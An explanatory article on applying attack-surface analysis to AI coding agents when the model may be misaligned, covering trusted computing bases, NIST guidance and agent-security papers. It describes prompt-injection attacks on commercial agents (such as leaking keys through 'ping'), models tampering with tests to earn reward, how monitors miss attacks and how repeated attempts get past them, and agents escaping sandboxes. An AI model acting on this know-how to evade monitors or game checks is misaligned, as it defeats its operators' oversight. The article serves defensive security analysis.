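# Attack-surface analysis when the AI model itself may be misaligned

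## What attack-surface analysis assumes about the system it protects

Attack-surface analysis is a method in computer security for judging how exposed a system is to attackers. The analyst lists the ways an attacker can put data into the system or get data or effects out of it. Together these make up the system's attack surface, and the developers then remove or guard as many of them as they can. Engineers began measuring the attack surfaces of operating systems in the early 2000s, and later those of web servers, mail servers and other software.

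Attack-surface analysis is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent is a language model that completes a task by repeatedly using software tools, for example to read a company's code, edit files and run commands. The model's behaviour comes from training, which can leave it misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against what its developer or deployer intended. A misaligned model can do damage with no outsider involved, so a list of outsiders' routes into the system may miss that damage entirely. How much of the older security work still applies depends on what its definitions assumed.

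### Counting the ways in

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea of an attack surface informally, for Windows. In 2003 Howard, Pincus and Wing gave it a first formal treatment in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They saw problems with both measures then in use. Counting known bugs misses undiscovered ones and gives equal weight to bugs that are easy and hard to exploit. Counting mentions in public security bulletins doesn't account for how a particular machine is configured. So they counted twenty kinds of features that attackers tend to use, such as open network sockets, enabled guest accounts and dynamic web pages. By this measure, a default installation of Windows Server 2003 was much less exposed than Windows NT 4 or Windows 2000. Turning on Microsoft's web server raised NT 4's score dramatically but Server 2003's only a little.

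Behind the count stands a model with two state machines, that is, abstract machines described by their possible states and the actions that lead from one state to another. One machine is the system and the other is the threat:

System-Under-Attack = (System ∥ Threat) × Goal

The sign ∥ means that the two machines run in combination, and Goal is the condition the adversary wants to bring about, for instance administrator access to a certain computer. An attack is a sequence of actions, in general from both machines, that ends with the goal satisfied and involves at least one vulnerability on the way. Howard and colleagues define vulnerabilities by comparing the system its designers intended with the system they actually built:

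Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Beh is the set of all runs a machine can produce, so the difference contains everything the real system can do that the intended one cannot. Their example is a program that should process any input of up to 512 characters and stop with an error message on anything longer. The programmer forgets to check the length, so a longer input can make the program execute code hidden in that input. Computing the difference requires somebody to write down the intended behaviour, which takes two lines for a length check.

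Howard's method also needed an expert to choose and weight the features. When Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing tried it on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to assign the weights, so they treated every feature alike. Their 2011 paper, *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, therefore replaced the expert's list with definitions. It models a system as an input/output automaton, which is a state machine with input, output and internal actions. The environment triggers the inputs, and the automaton performs the rest itself.

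- An *entry point* is a method (a callable piece of the program's code) that receives data from the environment. It is direct if the data comes straight from a user, another system or a shared data store, and indirect if the data comes by way of another method.
- An *exit point* is a method that sends data to the environment, again directly or through another method.
- A *channel* is a means of connecting to the system, such as a network socket.
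- An *untrusted data item* is something persistent, such as a file, a cookie or a database record, that both the system and the adversary can see and that the system reads or writes.

The attack surface is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C is the set of channels and I is the set of untrusted data items. It always belongs to a system in an environment, which Manadhata and Wing define as ⟨U, D, T⟩, where U is a user, D is the data store and T is the set of other systems. For simplicity, they allow just one user, who is the adversary. The model has no other place for an adversary. The system *s* is the target, and its actions matter as openings for U.

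A potential attack is any run of the system together with its environment in which at least one of the system's inputs or outputs occurs. From this Manadhata and Wing prove their main theorem. Suppose system A has everything on its attack surface that system B has, plus something more, and the two are otherwise alike. Then

attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B)

If A is B with one extra method, *m*, then every run possible with B is also possible with A. A also has at least one run that B cannot produce, because that run contains *m*.

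Read literally, the definition of a potential attack covers any run that contains an output. This includes a run in which the system writes something harmful to the data store without any prompting from U, but it also includes every harmless run with an output, and the weighting does not distinguish between them. Manadhata and Wing weight each resource by its damage potential (for a method, the privilege it runs with) and by the effort an attacker must make to acquire the access rights to use it. When the harm begins inside the system, there is no such effort to estimate, because the system already holds its own rights.

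### A mail server with one door closed

A small mail server makes the definitions concrete. An inventory of its methods might look like this.

| Method | Kind | Who is on the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listener for incoming mail | direct entry point | any machine on the internet |
| Mailbox access | direct entry and exit point | users with a password |
| Administration web page | direct entry and exit point | anyone who can reach the page |
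| Configuration reader | direct entry point | anyone who can write to the configuration file |
| Spam filter | indirect entry point | whoever sent the mail that the listener accepted |
| Outgoing delivery | direct exit point | other mail servers |

The sockets the server listens on are its channels. The configuration file and the stored mail are untrusted data items if an adversary can access them.

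The administrator now closes the web page. The server loses a method and its socket and gains nothing, so the theorem applies and the set of potential attacks has shrunk. If she had instead kept the page and put it behind an administrator's password, the attack surface would be the same set as before, but its *measurement* would fall because an attacker would need more access rights to use the page. If she had replaced the page with a remote-control program, neither surface would contain the other, so the theorem would not apply and she would need numerical weights to compare the two.

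None of this affects the quality of the code that remains. The mail listener may have the kind of missing length check described above, and the web page may have been the best-written part of the server. Manadhata and Wing note that a system with a large attack surface may still have few vulnerabilities. They present reducing the attack surface as a complement to improving the code, reasoning that vendors will always ship some errors but can make them harder to reach.

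A programmer on the mail-server project could add a few lines to the outgoing delivery method so that it sends a copy of every tenth message to his private address. The altered server would steal mail, but its attack surface and the resulting measurement would be identical to the original's, because the method, its channel and its data were already there. The metric would still do what Manadhata and Wing built it to do, which is to compare exposure to attackers in the environment, and that exposure would not have changed. The difference set of Howard and colleagues would contain the theft, provided somebody had written down that the server delivers mail to its addressee and to nobody else.

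### The parts that have to behave

An older line of work in computer security deals with the inside of the system. It came out of military computing, where people with different clearances shared one machine. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, gave the standard definition of a trusted computing base (TCB). The TCB is all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that enforce its security policy, which is the set of rules on who may do what with which data.

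*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the trusted computing base (TCB) as a small amount of software and hardware on which security depends, in contrast to "a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security". For example, a computer can fetch a digitally signed message from a disk that anybody might have tampered with, over a network that anybody might control, and still verify who signed it, because an altered message fails the signature check. The TCB includes the checking program and the keys, but not the disk or the network.

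They then qualify this by noting that a part outside the TCB can still do some harm, since a broken disk can lose the message. The designer should aim for a "fail-secure" system, in which the failure of an untrusted part may deny access that should have been granted but does not grant access that should have been denied. The size of the TCB therefore depends on the policy. The network is outside the TCB if the policy is only that nobody may forge mail, but inside it if the policy also requires every message to arrive within the hour.

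The core of most TCBs is a reference monitor, which checks each requested action against the policy and allows or refuses it. In Lampson and colleagues' account, a request comes from a principal and names an operation on an object, such as a file. The monitor has to identify the principal, look up the access rule for the object, and decide. James Anderson set out three requirements for the monitor in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, and the Orange Book adopted them. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it for every request, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

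Security engineers now call the requirement of constant invocation *complete mediation*, meaning that every security-relevant request must pass through the monitor. A mail server breaks this rule if it requires a password for mailbox access but lets its web page read the same mailboxes unchecked, no matter how good the password check is.

The seL4 kernel gives an idea of how small a TCB needs to be for formal verification. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, which controls memory and decides which programs may communicate with each other. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia published a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code conforms to its specification. The kernel then had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof took about eleven person-years, excluding work on general tools, and assumed that the compiler, assembly code and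 hardware were correct. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. A large language model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and people disagree about whether weights can belong in a TCB at all.

Two more rules limit what the parts outside the TCB can do. *Least privilege* means that each part receives only the permissions its task needs. The spam filter only has to read a message and return a verdict, so it can run without network access. If an attacker takes over the filter, it then cannot send the mail anywhere. *Information-flow control* means labelling data by origin or sensitivity and enforcing rules on where labelled data may go. In the Orange Book's military setting, the system had to keep Secret material out of Unclassified files unless someone with authority had downgraded it.

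Least privilege does little against the dishonest programmer, because outgoing delivery needs both to read mail and to send it. Information-flow control could stop him if every message were labeled with its addressee and a monitor outside the delivery program compared the label with the destination. That monitor would have to be part of the trusted computing base (TCB), but the delivery program would no longer need to be, at least for keeping mail secret.

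### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a trusted part is one the system relies on, whether or not it deserves that reliance. A part that does deserve it is called trustworthy. A design diagram is enough to identify the trusted parts, but establishing that a part is trustworthy takes evidence about the part itself, which the field calls assurance.

Lampson and colleagues analyse the security of everything in their distributed system except the encrypted channels and each machine's hardware and local operating system, which they assume to be trusted. They made this assumption because their argument needed a starting point, not because they had inspected the operating systems and found them sound. If one of the operating systems is faulty, their conclusions about that machine no longer hold. Designers try to keep the trusted computing base (TCB) small because each part they add to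 it is another part whose failure can break the security policy.

People can easily extend trust without noticing. Lampson and colleagues use a relation they call "speaks for": A speaks for B if, whenever A makes a statement, others can act as though B had made it. The connection from a terminal speaks for the person who has logged in there. If that person gives an AI agent her password or an equivalent token, the agent's requests arrive on a channel that speaks for her. When the agent asks to delete a mailbox, the monitor checks whether *she* may delete it, finds that she may, and allows it. The monitor is tamper-proof, the system invoked it, and it applied the rule correctly. The weak point is the handover of the credential, which in many deployments nobody treats as a security decision.

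### How training produces dispositions nobody wrote down

A language model can come to behave in unwanted ways without anyone having programmed it to, so there may be no extra lines for a careful colleague to find, as there were in the dishonest programmer's code.

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights. It takes in text and gives out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At the start of training the weights are random and the probabilities are useless. The training program then takes a passage of real text, looks at the probability *p* that the function gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a loss:

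loss = −log *p*

With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 when the right token has a probability of 0.01, and 0.7 when it has a probability of 0.5. The program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the better direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The engineers write the formula for the loss, choose the text and decide how large the function is. They do not specify what the function should do with an angry letter or half-finished code, so what it does with them is a by-product of getting the next token right.

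Developers then train the model further on tasks, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring program assigns a reward R, and the training program changes the weights, θ, according to a rule whose simplest form is

Δθ ∝ R · ∇ log π(actions | task)

Here π is the probability that the model takes those actions when given that task, and ∇ is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. So the rule makes the actions the model just took more likely, in proportion to the reward.

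Suppose a model's task is to repair a faulty program, and the reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. In a hundred attempts, the model repairs the program twelve times, and three times it changes the tests so that the faulty program passes. All fifteen attempts earn a reward of 1, and the update raises the probability of them all in the same way because the reward is the only information that enters the formula. Meeting the score without fulfilling its purpose is called specification gaming. After many rounds, the weights hold a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, which here includes a tendency to tamper with tests.

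A developer who notices a flaw in the scoring program can repair it. But training constrains behaviour only on the examples it contains, and many different settings of the weights would do equally well on all of those examples and still behave differently elsewhere. Testing gives the developer some evidence of which setting training produced, but tests are also only examples, so they leave other cases unchecked. The developer can't look up the model's behaviour in a line of code either. Researchers can work out some of what happens inside a model from its weights and internal activity, but they can't get close to a full account of how it will act.

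None of this implies that any particular model is misaligned. Most of the dispositions that training produces are ones the developer wanted. But Howard and colleagues defined a vulnerability by subtracting a system's intended behaviour from its actual behaviour, which is hard to do for a large model. The model's actual behaviour is far too extensive to enumerate, and its intended behaviour is mostly stated only in vague terms, such as "write good code and don't cheat".

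### Three sources of risk in US guidance

The US government has begun to separate harm that starts with an attacker from harm that starts with the model. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public for comments on the security of AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) leaves ordinary software flaws to one side and divides the risks that come from having a trained model inside the system into three classes:

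1. Adversarial data. An attacker reaches the model through what it reads, either by poisoning its training data or by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, an email or other material that the model will process.
2. Planted backdoors. Somebody has deliberately built in a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
3. Uncompromised models that nonetheless threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, for example because they game specifications or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives.

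Prompt injection fits Manadhata and Wing's model with little adjustment. The web page is an untrusted data item, the code that fetches it is an entry point, and whoever wrote the hidden instructions is U. Backdoors fit less well. There is an adversary, and the trigger may come in through an ordinary entry point, but the adversary did the decisive work before the system was switched on. For a misaligned model that nobody has tampered with, U can be absent. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* described this last risk as one of harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

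In its request for information, CAISI named least privilege among the mitigations already in use and asked whether some existing cybersecurity practices might be unsuitable for agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) puts the number of substantive replies at over 80. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. This is a mild finding, because the respondents were self-selected and could agree that a principle needs adapting without agreeing on how.

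Some of NIST's later work still focuses on attackers. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, open for comment until 18 December. It concentrates on attacks against agents and classifies them by criteria such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These criteria do not apply to a misaligned model with no attacker behind it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering dividing its revised incident-response guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

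The guidance that deals most directly with uncompromised models came out on 16 October 2026. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently CAISI under a new name, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". An "SI agent" in these texts is an AI agent, and the term implies nothing about how intelligent it is.

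NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. According to a footnote, actions caused by a prompt injection or an intentional backdoor count as instructed, and so are not the primary cause of a control incident. Another footnote explains that the AI system is the *source* of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the *target* of a cybersecurity incident. An agent could cause both at once by breaking into another company's computers without being instructed to. It could also cause a control incident without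 a break-in, for instance by making an unauthorised payment.

The ten practices are voluntary, and the technical ones are mostly familiar. They advise operators to give agents only the access their tasks require, restrict network connections to an approved list where they can, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. These measures place the agent outside the TCB and the gateway inside it. But the list also advises giving agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of the task. A sound gateway works regardless of the model's dispositions, while written instructions restrain only a model that is disposed to follow them, so an operator who relies on those instructions has put the model back inside the TCB.

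## One coding agent analysed twice, with the model trusted and untrusted

A coding agent has two different attack surfaces, depending on whether the analyst counts the model as part of the system to protect or as part of its environment. In an ordinary example, a developer gives the agent a task, such as fixing the bug described in issue 212, and it works for about an hour with little supervision. The agent consists of a language model and a host, the conventional software around the model. The host assembles the text the model reads. When the model writes a tool call (structured text that names a tool and its arguments), the host runs it and returns the result as more text.

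The model reads the developer's messages, files in the project's repository, web pages, and issue comments. Through the host, it can run shell commands, install packages, push code to the shared repository, and write notes to a memory file that it will read in later sessions.

### The surface with the model trusted

In the first analysis, the model is part of the trusted computing base (TCB). The adversary is then an outsider who has to get text to the model to make the agent do harm, so the entry points are the things the model reads.

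| Entry point | Who can write there | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's messages | the developer, and the source of anything she pastes in | an error log with an instruction in the middle |
| Repository files | contributors, and authors of any code copied in | a comment addressed to AI assistants |
| Issue comments | on a public project, anyone with an account | "to reproduce the bug, run this script" |
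| Web pages | whoever controls the page | text in white on a white background |
| Packages | the publisher | instructions in the package's documentation |
| Memory | whoever influenced an earlier session | a note saved last week that takes effect today |

*SoK*, a survey of the attack surface of AI agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), describes an attack of this sort. A user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The project's README file contains an instruction for any AI to download and run a program from a certain address, and the assistant does so through its shell.

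This surface also includes the shell, the network and the remote repository as exit points, because an outsider who has misled the model can use them to do damage or collect stolen data. Nobody expects the model to misuse them otherwise.

### The surface with the model untrusted

When the language model is untrusted, it sits outside the system, which is then the host alone. In Manadhata and Wing's model of an environment, the language model takes the place of U, the adversary. Every tool call is data from a hostile party, so every tool is a direct entry point. Web pages and issue comments no longer count as entry points, because they go to the language model, which the analyst already treats as hostile.

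| What the host offers | What a hostile call could do | What would limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shell | read any file within reach, leave a program running | a sandbox (a closed-off area of the machine) with no credentials in it |
| Package installation | run the publisher's setup script with the agent's permissions | a fixed list of packages |
| Push | put code where colleagues' machines will run it, delete branches | a credential valid for one branch only |
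| Memory | leave instructions for later sessions | a fresh memory for each task |
| Web requests | send out a secret as part of the address requested | a gateway with a list of approved sites |
| Edits to project files | weaken a test, alter a build script | review by another person |
| Report to the developer | persuade her to approve something | checks that don't rely on the report |

The reversal is clearest when the agent fetches a web page. The danger is in the returned page if the model is trusted, but in the requested address if it isn't, because the model writes that address. Packages appear in both inventories because a package can mislead the model through its documentation and can also run code directly on the host.

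Several system designs from 2026 start from the second inventory. *Tether* (2026), which describes a monitor for terminal agents, assumes that the adversary can produce any terminal command and knows the whole security policy, but cannot alter or bypass the monitor. *Kairos* (2026) assumes an agent that may be "fully adversarial" and try to mislead the monitor about the purpose of an action. These designs still rely on a good deal of trusted software. *Tether*'s TCB includes the operating system kernel, the system-call tracing layer, a file-system driver, a network proxy and the policy verification tools. It leaves kernel exploits and sandbox escapes out of scope, so it assumes the kind of containment that OpenAI's test agents broke out of in July 2026.

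### The same defences in a different order

The two inventories call for many of the same defences but give them different priorities. A reasonable ranking for the coding agent would be:

| Defence | Rank, model trusted | Rank, model untrusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening incoming text for hidden instructions | 1 | no effect on the model's own dispositions |
| Training the model to ignore third parties' instructions | 2 | no effect the operator can count on |
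| Sandbox with a list of approved network addresses | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow credentials that expire quickly | 4 | 2 |
| Review of code before anyone else runs it | 5 | 3 |

If the model can be trusted and causes harm only when somebody deceives it, screening its inputs removes the cause without restricting what the agent can do, and the sandbox is a backup in case screening fails. If the model may cause harm without being deceived, the sandbox and limits on the agent's credentials are the main defence, and code review becomes a security measure as well as a way of catching bugs.

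*An illustration with invented rates.* Suppose that the probability of harm from hostile input is p = 0.002 per task, and the probability of harm from the model's own disposition is q = 0.0005. Over 10,000 tasks the expected number of harms is

10,000 × (p + q) = 20 + 5 = 25

Closing every input channel to attackers would remove about 20 of these harms and leave about 5. If the operator instead left the inputs alone and limited the agent's actions, and the limits stopped a share r of harmful actions whatever their cause, 25 × (1 − r) harms would remain. The two approaches do equally well when r = p/(p + q) = 0.8, so limits that stop more than 80% of harmful actions would prevent more harm than closing every input channel. If q were only 0.00001, the limits would have to stop 99.5% to do as well. Which approach to prioritise therefore depends on the ratio of p to q, and an analyst who uses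 only the first inventory assumes that q is zero without estimating it.

No real filter is perfect, and the agent can't close the channel altogether because it has to read issue 212 to fix the bug. Assuming a single r is also generous, because a model trying to do harm might choose actions that the limits don't cover.

### NCC Group's models as threat actors

The security consultancy NCC Group had already published a method for treating a model as hostile, called Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, February 2024). The analyst treats each language model in an application as a potential threat actor and withholds any asset that a threat actor would not be given. Brauchler's main reason is that outsiders can influence almost any model that reads their data, but one example involves no outside attacker. In it, a factory model is supposed to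 stop production when conditions threaten lives. If the model malfunctions or is malicious, it could leave dangerous equipment running or keep shutting the factory down for no reason. Brauchler suggests that the factory can keep the model and add conventional checks that stop production under conditions known to be dangerous, even if the model does not.

A later version of the method is narrower. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, tells analysts to replace every model with a threat actor "or, for more precision", only those models that receive untrusted data. The talk also gives a rule for how far to trust a model, which amounts to

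trust(model) = the lowest trust(input) among everything it reads

Under this rule, a coding agent that reads only its developer's messages and her private files should be trusted as much as she is. That is right if hostile input is the only risk. To account for the model's own dispositions, the minimum would also have to include how much trust its training deserves.

Brauchler's *source/sink matrix* has the same gap. The analyst lists the model's data sources along one side and the places its output goes (the sinks) along the other, then looks for pairs where an attacker controls the source and wants to reach the sink. For the coding agent, one such pair is issue comments and the shell. To account for a misaligned model, the analyst adds one more source, the model itself, and marks it against every sink.

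### Where three papers put the model

Dehghantanha lists the model's weights and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) first among the components of the trusted computing base (TCB), ahead of the sandbox, the credential store and the index of private documents. Yet the same passage calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before it runs.

These statements can both hold, up to a point. Nobody should be able to tamper with the weights file, and even an untampered model may produce bad output. But if validation caught every harmful output, a tampered model could not break the security policy either, and the weights would not need to be in the TCB. Including them makes sense only if validation will miss some harmful output. The survey's five classes of adversary are an outsider without special access, a provider of malicious content, a supply-chain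 attacker, an insider and a compromised outside service. The model is not among them, so in the survey's scheme a harmful output that validation misses is a concern only when one of the five caused it.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, find that in many AI systems the model has become a central part of the trusted computing base (TCB), and they regard this as a problem. When developers train a model to follow a rule such as "never do X", it obeys only with some probability, which varies with the input and context. They call such a TCB probabilistic and opaque, and think it may be impossible to build provable defences on it.

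The same fourteen researchers then turned the problem into a position. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which first appeared in May and which they later revised, argue that developers must treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats any program a user starts. The model is outside the TCB and is a possible attacker of it. Code outside the model has to enforce the rules. (An appendix still describes the language model in Microsoft's Copilot as part of the TCB. The product's existing design and the design they want are different things, but a reader could easily miss the change of viewpoint.)

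Their scope is narrower than their architecture, because they leave scheming and other deception by models, "where the model is misaligned and there is no external attacker", to AI safety research. They distrust the model because outsiders can fool it. A sandbox works the same way whatever the reason for distrust, but the reason matters for some of their other mechanisms. They propose three lines of work: separating instructions from data inside the model's input, sandboxing with verified least-privilege policies, and information-flow control. Separating instructions from data is one of the most prominent problems on their agenda, but solving it would not address a harmful disposition in the model itself.

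### Eleven attacks by outsiders

As evidence, Christodorescu and colleagues analyse eleven attacks on commercial agents and other AI tools.

| Target | Where the attacker's text was | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's memory feature | a document or website | the app sent the user's later conversations to the attacker |
| Claude Code | a code file | the agent read secret keys and leaked them through the `ping` command |
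| Microsoft 365 Copilot | a message | private data left in a link that the user clicked |
| Devin, first attack | a website | the agent made its whole file system public |
| Devin, second attack | a site such as GitHub | secrets left through the shell or browser |
| Amp | an injected prompt | the agent edited its own settings and so ran unauthorised code |
| DeepSeek | an uploaded text file | a script in the victim's browser stole the login token |
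| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") | an injected prompt | the output contained control codes that the terminal executed |
| ChatGPT Operator | a GitHub issue | the agent copied personal data from a logged-in site to the attacker's page |
| Cursor | a ticket in the Jira issue tracker | the agent leaked passwords and cloud credentials |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | a web page | the agent pasted a malicious command into a terminal |

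All eleven examples began with an outsider, partly because ten of them are the published work of a co-author, Johann Rehberger, who looks for prompt injections. The list is good evidence that p is above zero for many products, but it provides no evidence about q.

The attacks also can't show which inventory is better, because each had a point where hostile text entered and a point where the damage occurred, and a defence at either could have stopped it. Christodorescu and colleagues find a failure of information-flow control in every attack, along with various failures of least privilege, complete mediation and other principles. In the Claude Code attack, the developers had required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for `ping`. `ping` looks up a site's address before contacting it, and the agent put the stolen keys in the site's name, so the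 lookup leaked them. A better filter on code files would have stopped that attacker. Restricting the addresses that `ping` could look up would have stopped both the attacker and a model that leaked the keys on its own.

### Monitors that are right 99% of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why a probabilistic TCB is a poor foundation. First, if a reference monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Second, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. Third, attackers can use search and optimisation to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. They ask the reader to imagine memory protection built on a hardware bit that works only with a certain probability.

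The first reason depends heavily on the third. If each attempt gets past the monitor independently with probability 0.01, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a monitor catches 99% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. A security mechanism can still be acceptable if it has some chance of failing. Someone could guess a 128-bit cryptographic key, with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ per guess, and the 2026 paper accepts probabilistic bounds like this. But the bound on the key holds for any guess the attacker makes, while the monitor's 99% is an average over a set of test inputs. An attacker who finds one input that the monitor misses can use it repeatedly, and may then succeed almost every time. Making the monitor deterministic would not help, because it would then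 fail on the same inputs every time.

So the value of a 99% monitor depends on who chooses the inputs. If the 5 expected harms from disposition in the illustration were all honest mistakes, which nobody chooses, a monitor that caught 99% of them would leave 0.05. A model deliberately trying to get past the monitor would be more dangerous, but it would have to make its attempts where the host can count them. If the host shuts the agent down after three refusals, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the model succeeds about 3% of the time. This limit doesn't constrain an outsider who can start new sessions at will, or a model that has good reason to expect its first attempt to work.

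A 99% monitor that is a large model can meet only two of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Conventional code can make it tamper-proof and invoke it for every request, but nobody can analyse and test it completely. *Kairos* separates these properties. Its design guarantees that every effect leaving the sandbox passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside ever observes an effect the monitor refused. These guarantees would hold even if the monitor approved everything, so the protection they provide depends on how good its decisions are.

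### When the monitor is another model

Developers use models as monitors because many rules are hard to write as code. Christodorescu and colleagues object that such monitors tend to fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor, because they learned from similar data. Two monitors that each miss 1% of attacks will both miss one attack in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same attacks.

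Designers have had trouble keeping models out of the TCB. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, has two language-model classifiers inside its TCB and lists this as a limitation. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts all classifiers outside the TCB but lets some policy evaluations, such as whether data is sensitive, depend on them. The deterministic code then enforces the classifier's answer, so if the classifier labels a file of passwords as harmless, the code will release the file even if it works as designed. The classifier is therefore part of the TCB, although the design places it outside.

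Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses a model in this position on a large scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, originally running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Its threat model covers overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and the classifier doesn't see a hostile web page that misled the agent. Because the two models don't read the same text, this partly addresses the worry about shared failures, but they could still share dispositions.

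The design lacks complete mediation because the classifier does not check edits to files inside the project. The rationale is that developers can review these edits later through version control. In the second inventory, which treats the model as untrusted, the edits are a serious entry point because a build script altered on one machine may run on another.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not consented to overwriting the project's history. Auto mode hands control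 back to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. At a miss rate of 17%, at least one of three independent attempts would get past the classifier 43% of the time, so this monitor is far from the 99% in the argument.

The user it replaces is also fallible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. Still, anyone who rejects a 99% monitor as too unreliable has far more reason to reject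 human approval, which security designs routinely rely on. *Agent libOS* (2026), which assumes that an adversary may control the model's output, includes the human operator in its TCB whenever the operator approves an action.

Anthropic's counts also allow a rough check on whether different kinds of monitor tend to miss the same commands. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding a person as a second monitor therefore helped less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

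Anthropic's two other tests dealt with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence about the monitor, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The attackers had also optimised their attacks against an older model and not against auto mode, so the test does not address the argument about attackers who search for the monitor's weak points.

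### Robust models and the cost of restrictions

The main objection Christodorescu and colleagues consider is that a sufficiently robust model would be enough protection, and that restrictions outside the model require too much engineering and sacrifice too much speed and usefulness. They reply that complete robustness is hard even to define, because the model would have to judge perfectly what the user meant and whether an instruction could do harm. They add that small changes in a model's input can produce very different behaviour, which they consider unacceptable when the model can delete or leak data.

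Their own approach also faces the difficulty of defining harm. They acknowledge that a policy such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express. Moving the decision out of the model does not make "sensitive" easier to define. When the model may be misaligned, the objection has a different weakness, because robustness to hostile input would bring p to zero in the illustration but leave q unchanged.

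They concede a trade-off between security and usefulness. Preventing an agent from copying text from the browser into a terminal without the user's consent would stop the ClickFix attack, but it would also restrict legitimate work and leave the user to decide which text is safe. Least privilege is difficult to apply because the task can change. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues in 2025, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745, so the agent should only be able to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. Clearing the agent's context and working out new permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

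Information-flow control runs into a similar problem. A model mixes everything it reads, so the safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs:

labels(output) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ …

After the coding agent has read one web page, everything it writes counts as coming partly from the web. A rule against pushing untrusted material would then block every push. CaMeL, an agent design that checks the model's plan, is one attempt to keep web material labelled separately from the rest.

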